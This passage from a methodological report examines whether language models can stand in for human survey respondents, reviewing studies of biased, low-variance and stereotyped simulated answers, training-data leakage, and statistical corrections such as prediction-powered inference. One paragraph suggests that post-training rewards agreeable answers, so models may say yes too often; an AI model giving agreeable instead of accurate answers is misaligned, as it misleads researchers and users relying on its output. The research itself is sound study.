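ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and its partisans were too hostile to one another. Bisbee and colleagues showed what this would do to a researcher planning a study of whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change, the study needs roughly this many people:

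n = (4.29 × standard deviation ÷ size of the change)²

In the human data, the standard deviation was 31.4 and the change was 7.8, so the study needs about 300 people to detect the change. In ChatGPT's answers, the standard deviation was 16.1 and the change was 12.5. Using these figures, with a correction for small samples, a researcher would calculate that 33 people were enough. A study of 33 real people would detect the change less than a third of the time.

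Regressions on ChatGPT's answers were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues predicted the ratings from characteristics such as age, race, income and party, once with the human answers and once with ChatGPT's. The coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and about a third of those had opposite signs. A researcher using ChatGPT would therefore have reported an effect in the wrong direction for roughly one coefficient in seven.

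In July 2023, the team repeated a prompt they had first used in April. OpenAI had updated the model in between, and the coldest ratings were now warmer and the warmest slightly cooler. A successful comparison with a survey therefore applies only to the model version tested, and a researcher who can no longer use that version has to repeat the comparison.

Both papers report early results on models that are long out of date. They remain useful because they show that a model can pass the easier tests and fail the harder ones, and later work has found the same pattern with newer models.

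### German votes and American musical tastes

Germany has six main parties, so a person's party identification predicts their vote less well than it does in the United States. *Vox Populi, Vox AI* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict the votes of 1,905 respondents to a survey taken after the 2017 German election. The prompts were in German and gave 13 characteristics of each respondent, including party identification, ideology and views on immigration.

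Only 46% of the predictions matched the reported votes. The shares for the two largest parties were about right, but GPT-3.5 predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left and too few for the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). A regression using the same information predicted better for every party, but it was fitted to these respondents' own votes, which gave it an advantage.

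von der Heyde and colleagues trace much of the error to party identification. GPT-3.5 mostly had people vote for the party they identified with, but only half of the FDP's and AfD's voters identified with the party they chose. It also missed that people who wanted to limit immigration were more likely to vote for the AfD. Conversely, its answers linked living in East Germany to voting for the Left or the AfD, a link that disappeared in the human data once the regression accounted for other characteristics. A researcher who wanted to know why people voted for the AfD would have got plausible but wrong answers.

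Musical taste is a less common subject of written argument. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated all 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts. Each simulated person had a real respondent's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, and answered whether they liked each of 17 genres. The table gives the percentage who liked each of five genres.

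| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 45 | 61 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 76 | 89 |
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

On average, real people liked 24% of the 17 genres, while the simulated people liked 40–46%. Someone who tested only hip-hop would have wrongly concluded that models estimate tastes well.

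The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. With other characteristics held constant, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, but the gap was about 56 points in the simulated samples. White respondents were 7.5 points more likely than others to like pop music, while simulated white respondents were about 17 points less likely. Income was clearly related to a taste for classical music among simulated respondents, but not among real ones. The simulated pattern would have fitted the mid-twentieth century better, when Americans' tastes followed class more closely.

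The models were slightly less accurate about people who were richer, more educated or white. If the models were inaccurate simply because some groups write less, they should have been least accurate about poorer, less educated and non-white respondents. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reproduce the tastes of a privileged group. Boelaert and colleagues' work on machine bias also counts against that idea.

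Ma and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which their design can't test. One is that post-training rewards agreeable answers, so models may answer yes too often. The other is that text contains many statements that opera is for the elite or hip-hop for the young, but few records of everything one person listens to. If they are right, models should do better on subjects people debate, such as elections, than on habits people rarely describe.

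### Which opinions go together

A model could get every genre's popularity right and still be wrong about who likes each one. Ma and colleagues measured how closely each pair of tastes was linked, using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The simulated samples linked the wrong genres, although the average over all 136 pairs was 0.25, close to the 0.26 among people. The link between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among people but 0.04 in the simulated samples, while the link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among people but 0.61 in the simulated samples. Across all pairs, the simulated and human values correlated at only 0.06.

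Cramér's V doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative, so the 0.61 may mean that simulated people who like hip-hop avoid bluegrass. The figures also pool three models whose simulated people differ in how often they like each genre, and that difference alone can create associations between genres. Neither point makes the simulated tastes more realistic, but both make it harder to explain a particular association.

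*Beyond Marginal Distributions* applied a similar test to 175 questions from the World Values Survey. For each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, it calculated the average answer to each question. It then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups and compared the correlations in the model's answers with those in people's answers.

| Answers compared with the human pattern | Agreement |
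|---|---|
| Phi-3 with persona prompts | 0.16 |
| Phi-3 fine-tuned on posts from each group's Reddit forum | 0.09 |
| One random half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 |

The fine-tuned version was closer to the human survey on the share of people giving each answer, but further from it on the correlations between answers. A researcher who chose between the two versions by answer shares would therefore have picked the worse one for studying how values relate to each other. The study used one small model and only English prompts, so its results are weak evidence about larger models.

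The score itself also has a weakness, because it uses only group averages. Suppose that within a group, people who trust strangers also tend to trust the courts. Shuffling the answers about courts among the group's members would remove this link without changing the group's averages or the score. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proved that this holds for any such shuffling within groups. In their data, a program that drew each answer independently, in proportion to how often humans gave it, scored 0.994, when the most that could be expected was 0.995.

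They therefore compare each respondent's full set of answers. In a survey with 20 yes-or-no questions, half of the people might answer yes to everything and the other half no to everything. Simulated respondents who answered each question independently, with yes and no equally likely, would match the 50–50 split on every question, but only about one in 500,000 would have the same answers as anyone in the population.

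Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the 2024 election study. They divided people into groups by up to eight characteristics and had six models simulate 100 members of each group. The models answered one question at a time and could see up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. For every real person, the researchers found the most similar simulated person, then calculated what they call the respondent coverage gap:

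coverage gap = distance from people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from people to the nearest other person

Each distance is the 95th percentile, so the measure focuses on the people the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
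|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A statistical model of shares and pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers with the right shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with their answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models did worse than a method that ignores every link between answers. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the statistical methods used answers from the same people they were tested on, and they require a survey. The models also failed the comparison with a second human sample, which doesn't have this problem. Correcting the models' answer shares reduced the gap but didn't close it.

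The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3, for example, simulated people who were too typical, so unusual respondents had no counterpart among them. On the election study, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models produced combinations of answers unlike those of any respondent. Changing the temperature made little difference to the gap between simulated and real respondents. Showing the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers narrowed the gap in every case, so this method is recommended for studies that need realistic individuals.

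Most of the models were small or set to reason as little as possible. On a subset of the groups, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed the independent answers on the election study, but not the statistical model of pairwise links. Newer models might, but until one does, silicon samples are a poor basis for claims about kinds of people, such as how many religious Americans both support legal abortion and distrust the police.

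### Groups as outsiders describe them

The exaggerated differences in musical taste resemble what people say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that models told to speak as members of a group often sounded more like outsiders imitating that group. They argue that this happens because the people who wrote the training text rarely say who they are. A phrase such as "a blind person" is more common in text about blind people than in text by them.

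To repeat the test on a survey question, a researcher needs answers from the group's members and guesses from outsiders about how members would answer. Suppose 55% of members agree with a statement, outsiders guess 80%, and the model's figure is 78%. The model's figure is 23 points above the members' actual rate but only 2 points below the outsiders' guess. Comparing the model with members alone would reveal the 23-point error but not its likely source, the group's reputation among outsiders.

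Most studies lack the outsiders' guesses, so their evidence is indirect. In Ma and colleagues' data, women were 5 points more likely than men to like country music, which runs against the stereotype. The models nearly erased that gap while enlarging the stereotypical ones. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a working draft, compared 18 models with a large American survey of policy opinions. The models relied heavily on a respondent's party and did much worse on rarer combinations, such as Black Republicans. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use models to study hard-to-reach groups, because surveys are most needed for people who don't fit their group's reputation.

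A stereotype isn't always wrong, and researchers may want to study one directly. Model answers that follow a group's reputation may be good evidence of what a society believes about that group, if the researcher checks them against what outsiders say and doesn't present them as the group's own opinions.

### Whether a group shares one culture

Researchers often compare a model with "the" view of a country, which may not exist. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, tests whether a group's answers fit a single shared pattern. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, describe a version that works as follows:

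1. Correlate each pair of respondents across all the questions, to see who answers alike.
2. Find the one pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. If it accounts for a large share, the group may have a common culture.
3. Score each respondent by how closely they follow the pattern. The theory calls this score cultural competence.
4. Average the answers, giving more weight to respondents with higher scores.

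If three people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 answer 4, 4 and 1, the consensus answer is (0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 1.8 = 3.5, compared with a plain average of 3. A high score means that someone is typical, not that they are right or well informed.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied this method to ten countries and 12 subjects in the World Values Survey. Ten models answered for each country under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country. The researchers looked for a consensus among the people and among the models separately, and found three kinds of mismatch. On religion, the models' consensus answers mostly matched people's, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness, in the five countries the researchers classed as having a single culture, people shared a pattern of answers that the models largely failed to reproduce. On science and technology,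 the models agreed with one another, but their shared answers matched the human consensus less than half the time.

A weakness of this comparison is that the 60 sets of answers vary by developer and prompt and don't represent 60 simulated citizens. Agreement among them therefore doesn't show how much disagreement any one model would predict among Peruvians.

The method can also make a divided country look united. Suppose a population consists of two camps that give opposite answers to everything. One pattern accounts for all the agreement and disagreement, and one camp scores positive on it while the other scores negative. Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign when they calculate competence, so both camps would appear to share a culture perfectly, and the consensus answer would fall between them, at a position nobody holds. Researchers should therefore check the signs before averaging and,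 if many are negative, compare the model with each camp separately.

### Faults in the human benchmark

Surveys have errors too, and sampling error is the easiest to measure. If 60% of a population agrees, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000, but 7 points for a subgroup of 50 within it. The survey therefore can't distinguish a model that is 5 points off for that subgroup from a perfect one. Comparing two halves of the human sample, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does, shows how close a match is possible. The samples should also be the same size, because a larger one is more likely to contain someone similar to any given person. When Kumagae and Kaneko's statistical model generated 1,000 people per group instead of 100, its coverage gap fell below 1, which would wrongly imply that it was better than people.

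How consistently people answer limits how accurately a model can predict an individual's answers. Shor and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that compared simulated answers with the answers the same people gave when asked again two weeks later. Without such a retest, a 70% match could be poor or close to the best possible.

Response rates to surveys have fallen for decades, and people who still respond can differ from those who don't in ways that neither a larger sample nor weighting by age or education corrects. Respondents may also misreport what they did. The German study compared GPT-3.5's output with the votes people said they had cast, so some of the model's apparent errors may be due to misreported votes.

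Comparisons between countries also depend on translation. If a question is worded more mildly in one language than in another, more people will agree with the milder version, and a model that represented both countries correctly would appear to be wrong about one of them. Giving both versions to bilingual people can reveal the problem. Even a perfect translation keeps the original survey's choice of questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and contains Western assumptions, so even a model that matches its results well has been tested on questions that may matter less outside the West.

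Another difficulty is that a survey may be older than much of the text a model was trained on. Ma and colleagues told the models that the year was 2012, but the training data included years of later text. If a model overstates how many people liked electronic music in 2012, it may be describing a later public correctly. Repeated surveys show how fast opinion changes. If agreement rose by 8 points between the last two rounds, a 5-point gap between the model's answer and the latest round may reflect a further change in opinion. Using a survey taken after the model's training ended also prevents leakage, in which the published results are already in the training data.

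Survey respondents now often use chatbots to answer, as Ma and colleagues note, so newer surveys may contain the model-written answers that Karjus warned about. These answers make models seem closer to human opinion than they are. In the worked example, 60% of people agree and the aligned model agrees 88% of the time. If one respondent in five pasted in that model's answer, measured agreement would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 88 = 65.6%, and the model's error would appear to be 22 points instead of 28. The pasted answers would also make the human sample less varied, which would hide the model's lack of variety. Face-to-face interviews avoid most of this problem, but they cost far more than the online panels that researchers usually use for recent data.

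## Correcting model answers with a sample of people

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss an approach called validate-then-simulate, in which researchers compare a model with people where they have human data, then rely on the model where they don't. For example, if a model has matched a survey on fifty questions, researchers might use the model alone for the fifty-first. This would save a lot of money, because a person's answer can cost several dollars and a model's less than a cent. Hullman and colleagues think the approach can help researchers explore ideas but can't support firm conclusions about people. For those, they recommend using a sample of people to correct the model's errors.

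### Successes and false positives

Some of the best evidence for substituting models for people comes from repeating existing experiments with simulated participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 preregistered survey experiments, then compared their answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for studies not yet published. The later journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

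A larger collection of experiments gave more mixed results. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Cui, Li and Zhou simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Each figure is the highest for any model, and the two may come from different models. If one model had both rates, it would produce significant results about equally often whether or not the original study had found an effect, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from a significant result.

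Simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 in those 156 experiments. The simulated effects were too large on average, as in the 70 survey experiments. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%.

The original experiments are an imperfect standard too. Some of the 83% may be real effects that a small study missed. Published findings can also fail to replicate. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project whose success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. If a model reproduces a finding that then fails with new participants, it has matched the published literature but not how people respond.

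A different approach is to simulate particular individuals. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with about 1,000 people and had the agents answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Hullman and colleagues report that the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. So if people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the agents would match them on 0.85 × 80% = 68% of questions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a newer study which found that such "digital twins" don't yet replicate the views of the people they imitate. Each twin also requires an interview, so researchers still have to recruit people.

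### Two conditions for replacing people

If a model's errors were much the same on all questions, good results on some would justify using the model in place of people on others. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that they are, including Boelaert and colleagues' finding that the direction of the error changes from topic to topic. Few studies have checked whether good results carry over to new questions. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons between models and human participants and found only one, the study of 70 experiments, that tested predictions on new scenarios against human forecasts.

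Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, work out what would have to be true for substitution to be safe. They treat the model as a black box, so their conditions apply to any model, including ones that don't exist yet. As Hullman and colleagues summarise them, there are two:

- No leakage: the questions used to test the model, and people's answers to them, must not be in its training text.
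- Harmless errors: replacing people's answers with the model's must leave the quantity the researcher is estimating unchanged.

Leakage makes a test easier than the task that follows, so the test understates the model's error. Suppose a model's estimates are off by an average of 3 percentage points on questions that were in its training data and 15 points on other questions. If 80% of the test questions were in the training data, the average error in the test is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 points. If only 10% of the questions the researcher wants to ask next were in the training data, the average error on those questions is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.8 points.

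To look for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the official descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 word for word. Telling the model to ignore everything after the date of the bill only reduced that number to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Researchers can run this test on survey questions and published tables of results. An exact completion is strong evidence of leakage, but failing to complete the text doesn't rule it out, since a model can benefit from text it can't reproduce.

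A researcher can avoid leakage by using a model whose weights were public before the survey began, or by testing the model on answers that have never left a secure archive. They can also define a complete set of questions and test the model on a random sample of them. If the model has memorised part of the set, it has probably memorised a similar share of the sample, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole set, though not for questions outside it.

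Leakage can't explain every success. Besides the unpublished experiments, *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* ("AI can test personality and predict human responses"; Feng, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote two new personality questionnaires and very accurately predicted the average answers before 600 people filled them in. But the lead author expects weaker results in other languages and cultures, because models learn mainly from English text. So a model can meet the first condition and predict well in one country but still be a poor substitute for people in another.

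### Why accurate answers can give a wrong result

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because high accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a researcher wants to know how agreement with a statement differs between two equally large parties. She runs the regression

agreement = a + b × party

where agreement is 1 or 0 for each person, and party is 1 for members of party A and 0 for members of party B. The coefficient b is then the difference between the two parties' rates of agreement.

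| | Party A | Party B | Overall | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Model, errors follow party | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Model, same error for both | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.20 |

In the second row, the model is wrong about only 10% of the people in each party. But it always errs by making members of A agree and members of B disagree, as a model would if it relied on the parties' reputations. Its answers are 90% accurate and its overall figure is exactly right, yet it doubles the difference between the parties. In general,

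b from the model = b from people + (average error in A − average error in B)

which here is 0.20 + (0.10 − (−0.10)) = 0.40. Simulating more people doesn't help. With 5,000 simulated members of each party, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.38 to 0.42, well away from the true value.

In the third row, the model is also wrong about 10% of each party, but it always errs towards agreement, so b is correct and the overall figure is 10 points too high. The same amount of error can therefore ruin one claim without affecting another. Comparisons with surveys have repeatedly shown that models exaggerate differences between groups, so someone studying a culture is more likely to face the kind of error in the second row.

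Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues that shows how errors in a model's labels can distort a typical analysis. The model labelled data with 90% accuracy, and the researchers put the labels into a regression as if they were all correct. The estimate was biased by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

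Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version. Even if a model's errors are always small, they can still correlate with the variables in some analysis. A researcher can safely use the model's answers for every possible analysis only if they match people's answers exactly. The errors may be harmless for a single analysis, but she needs people's answers to the same question to find out. She can also use those answers to correct the model's.

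### Prediction-powered inference

In the worked example, 60% of a population agree with a statement, while the aligned model agrees 88% of the time. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the population figure interviews 400 people chosen at random, and 60% of them agree. She gives the model each person's age, education, region and so on, and has it predict whether that person agrees. The model predicts agreement for 87% of the 400. She then has it make predictions for 10,000 other people from the same population, whose characteristics she has from a census but whose opinions she doesn't know. It predicts agreement for 88% of them.

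For the 400 people, the model's figure is 0.87 − 0.60 = 0.27 too high. Subtracting this error from the figure for the 10,000 gives

0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61

The same calculation in a different order is

0.60 − (0.87 − 0.88) = 0.61

This version starts from what people said and makes a small adjustment for who was in the sample. The model predicted slightly less agreement among the 400 than among the 10,000, so the 400 may by chance include slightly too few of the kinds of people who agree.

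Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Its general form for an average is

corrected average = people's average − λ × (model's average for those people − model's average for the others)

where λ (lambda) is the weight given to the model. With λ at 0, the researcher ignores the model, and with λ at 1 she makes the full adjustment. If both groups are random draws from the same population, the model's two averages are equal except for chance, so the bracket is zero on average. The correction therefore adds no bias for any fixed λ, however wrong the model is. A model that said "yes" to everyone would have averages of 1 and 1, and the estimate would stay at 0.60.

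### How much the predictions add

A bad model can't bias the corrected average, but it can make it less precise. Write V for the variance of people's answers, W for the variance of the predictions, C for the covariance between the two, n for the number of people interviewed and N for the number of others. The variance of the corrected average is

(V − 2λC + λ²W)/n + λ²W/N

The term with C makes the variance smaller, and the terms with W make it larger. Whether the predictions help depends on which effect wins, and so on how closely the predictions follow individual answers. Suppose the 400 people divide like this:

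| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | 229 | 11 |
| Person disagrees | 119 | 41 |

The model correctly predicts the answers of 270 of the 400 people, or 67.5%, whereas guessing "yes" for everyone would be right 60% of the time. The correlation between predictions and answers is about 0.3.

With a correlation of 0.3, V is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, W is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113, and C is 0.3 × √(0.24 × 0.113) = 0.049. Without the model, the standard error is √(0.24/400) = 0.0245. With the full adjustment, it is 0.0254, so the researcher's 10,400 predictions have made her estimate slightly less precise.

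The remedy is a smaller weight. The variance is lowest when

λ = C ÷ (W × (1 + n/N))

which is 0.42 here. The corrected average becomes 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.01 = 0.604, and its standard error falls to 0.0234. The 95% confidence interval narrows from ±4.8 percentage points to ±4.6.

Putting the best λ back into the variance formula shows how many people the combined data are worth. This number is the effective sample size:

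effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

where r is the correlation. For the example it is 438. Perfect predictions would give 10,400, the same as interviewing everybody. With an unlimited number of free predictions, n/N disappears and the formula becomes n/(1 − r²).

| Correlation | 400 people are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |

Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions add very little. The correlation is also limited when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. If 60% of people agree and the model predicts "yes" for 87%, the correlation can't exceed 0.47, even if the model correctly predicts "yes" for every person who agrees. Predicted probabilities, such as 0.7 for one person and 0.9 for another, may do better because they can distinguish between people who would all get a "yes".

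### The mixed subjects design

A researcher planning a study with this correction must decide how many people to interview and how many predictions to buy. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". They extend prediction-powered inference, define a correlation that measures how interchangeable human responses and predictions are for a given estimate, and show how to choose the cheapest mix that reaches the required precision.

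That choice depends partly on prices. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) illustrates its software with prices of $5 per interview and one cent per prediction. At those prices, the 10,400 predictions in the worked example cost $104 and add the equivalent of 38 interviews, which would cost $190. If the correlation were 0.2, the predictions would add the equivalent of 16 interviews, which would cost $80, and the researcher would do better to spend the $104 on interviews.

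In van Loon and Kanopka's illustration, which uses invented data, the software recommends spending a $5,000 budget on interviews with 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 interviews and no predictions. The improvement is large because the invented predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For a real question, the software can estimate the correlation from a pilot study.

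The design also works for comparisons. To test whether rewording a question changes people's answers, a researcher randomly assigns one wording to each person, corrects the average for each wording and subtracts one from the other. She can use a separate λ for each wording if the model predicts one better. She can also have the model predict every person's answer under both wordings. People with a high prediction under one wording usually have a high prediction under the other, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka derive a family of such estimators that are unbiased even in small samples if the study meets certain design conditions.

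To compare two parties or two regions, the researcher corrects each group's average with answers from people in that group. In the party example, comparing the model's answers with the human sample would reveal the 10-point errors in opposite directions, and subtracting them would bring b back to about 0.20. The sample needs enough people from each group to estimate that group's error well. A sample of 400 that includes 12 members of a religious minority can correct the national figure, but 12 people are too few to correct the minority's own figure reliably.

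Researchers often deliberately interview extra members of small groups. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning accounts for this by weighting each person by 1 divided by their chance of selection. Another method uses the human sample to predict the model's error for each kind of person, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. This method depends on learning the pattern of errors correctly, which is difficult with a small sample.

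### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the people interviewed represent the target population, because the method moves the model's figure towards their answers. If the 400 came from an online panel where 70% agree, the corrected figure would be about 0.70, and a million more predictions would make that wrong figure look more certain without correcting it. All the survey faults described in the previous section, such as low response rates and respondents who paste in answers from a chatbot, carry over into the corrected estimate.

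The people in the prediction-only group must also represent the same population. Suppose the researcher invents 10,000 personas instead of drawing people from a census, and makes too many of them young city-dwellers, for whom the model nearly always predicts agreement. If the predictions average 0.95, the full adjustment gives 0.60 − (0.87 − 0.95) = 0.68. With people drawn from the census, the same adjustment gave 0.61, so the personas account for 7 of the 8 points of error. Weighting can correct either group if it is skewed in a known way, but only for characteristics the researcher has measured.

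The researcher must use the same model version, prompt and settings for both groups, and must not train the model on the human answers used for the correction. A model trained on those answers would have a smaller error on the people who gave them than on everyone else. Choosing λ from the same answers causes a milder form of this problem. The usual solution is cross-fitting, in which the researcher splits the human sample in half, uses one half to choose λ for the other, and then swaps the halves.

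This requirement is weaker than Ludwig and colleagues' first condition. A model can be trained on text about the survey topic, or even about earlier rounds of the same survey, as long as it hasn't been given these respondents' answers. Past surveys can then improve the predictions without biasing the result.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about averages over many studies, so a single corrected estimate can still be wrong by chance. Hullman and colleagues say researchers often overlook this. The correction also applies to only one quantity at a time. Correcting the share who agree doesn't fix the individual answers of the 10,000 simulated people, so a researcher still can't use them to study which opinions go together. She can correct a correlation or a regression coefficient separately if the 400 people answered all the questions involved. She can't correct the model's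 answers to a question that no real people have answered.

### Measured gains

The gains for opinions and choices have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human answers in each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. By the formula for the effective sample size, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human answers.

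Gains can be larger when a model labels texts. Ludwig and colleagues had models sort congressional bills by policy topic and corrected the results with human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples for many combinations of model, prompt, topic and regression. Uncorrected regressions were often badly biased, but the corrected ones were almost unbiased, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The corrected regressions were also more precise than regressions on the 250 human labels alone. A bill's description contains most of the information a reader needs to identify its topic, whereas much of a person's opinion can't be predicted from their age, job and region.

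In the bill study, different models and prompts gave uncorrected regression coefficients of different sizes and even opposite signs, so a researcher could have searched for the combination that supported her theory. After correction, every combination estimates the same quantity, and a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on three experiments about foreign policy. The human participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader heard from advisers. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. GPT-4o agents with personas based on survey respondents repeated the experiments, discussing the choice first in the group versions. The simulated effect had the same direction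 as the human one in five of the six group comparisons.

For people deciding alone, Zhu and colleagues then estimated each effect in three ways, as if they had only a quarter of the human answers. The table shows how far each method's estimates were, on average, from the results with all the human answers.

| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.086 |
| People and model, weighted | 0.085 |
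| People and model, full adjustment | 0.100 |

The weighted correction hardly improved on the estimate from people's answers alone, and the full adjustment was worse, as in the worked example. The typical estimated weight was 0.11 to 0.12. The weighted correction halved the typical error of the raw simulation, from 0.224 to 0.112, but this mostly shows the value of having human answers. A study that reports a corrected estimate should compare it with an estimate from the same people without the model.

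Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on skewed human samples, in which some kinds of people were over-represented. In principle, the model's predictions for the full range of people might make up for the skew. Across 120,000 simulated samples, the adjustment went in the right direction 53.9% of the time, little better than chance, and reduced the error 40.7% of the time. On average, it made the error larger for every experiment and sample size. To correct a skewed sample, the model has to predict accurately how the effect differs between kinds of people. GPT-4o's predictions missed all six statistically significant differences in the human data and showed eleven that the human data didn't.

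GPT-4o is an old model, and more accurate predictions would increase the gains. Fine-tuning is one way to improve accuracy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments with about 400,000 participants. This improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data.

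### How much data a model's knowledge replaces

The effective sample size depends on how many people a researcher has already interviewed. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) instead measure the equivalent sample size. This is the smallest number of people whose data would let an ordinary machine-learning algorithm predict individuals as well as a language model given no data from the study.

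To estimate the equivalent sample size, they measure the language model's average prediction error, train the algorithm on blocks of data of increasing size, and test each version on the people outside its block. The estimate is the block size at which the algorithm's error falls to the language model's.

Gao and colleagues applied this to the 2021 round of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They used open models with documented training cut-offs to limit leakage, and described each respondent's age, job, education, family and other characteristics in the prompt. The language model predicted home ownership about as accurately as data from 600 respondents would, but predicted hourly wages only about as accurately as data from 20. A researcher with data on a few dozen workers would therefore predict wages better from that data than from the language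 model.

A model can be good at telling likely homeowners from likely renters and still greatly overestimate the share of Americans who own homes. The figure of 600 therefore doesn't mean that asking the model estimates that share as well as a survey of 600 people would. The figure also depends on the algorithm used for comparison, since a better algorithm would need fewer people to match the model.

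Prediction-powered inference works with any source of predictions, so researchers can use the equivalent sample size to choose among sources. If an earlier survey asked 5,000 people the same question, an algorithm trained on their answers will probably predict better than a language model. A language model is most useful for new questions, on which no such data exist, but its accuracy on those questions is also the hardest to judge in advance.

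### Choosing what to ask people

A language model that adds too little precision to be worth including in the estimate can still help plan the survey. Hullman and colleagues discuss this as simulate-then-validate. A researcher with 40 possible questions about trust, but only enough money to ask ten, could simulate answers to all 40 and then ask people the ten on which the simulated answers differ most between regions. Her conclusions would rest only on the human answers, so a bad simulation would waste part of the survey without producing a false result.

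But the simulation can mislead her about which questions to choose. Many effects in social science are small, and even a slight bias in a model can hide or reverse them. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones. Screening by simulation also favours questions on which groups differ as their reputations suggest, and drops those where the difference would be surprising. She can limit this by choosing a few of the ten questions at random from those the simulation ranked low.

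## Working where no human data exist: past societies and unreachable groups

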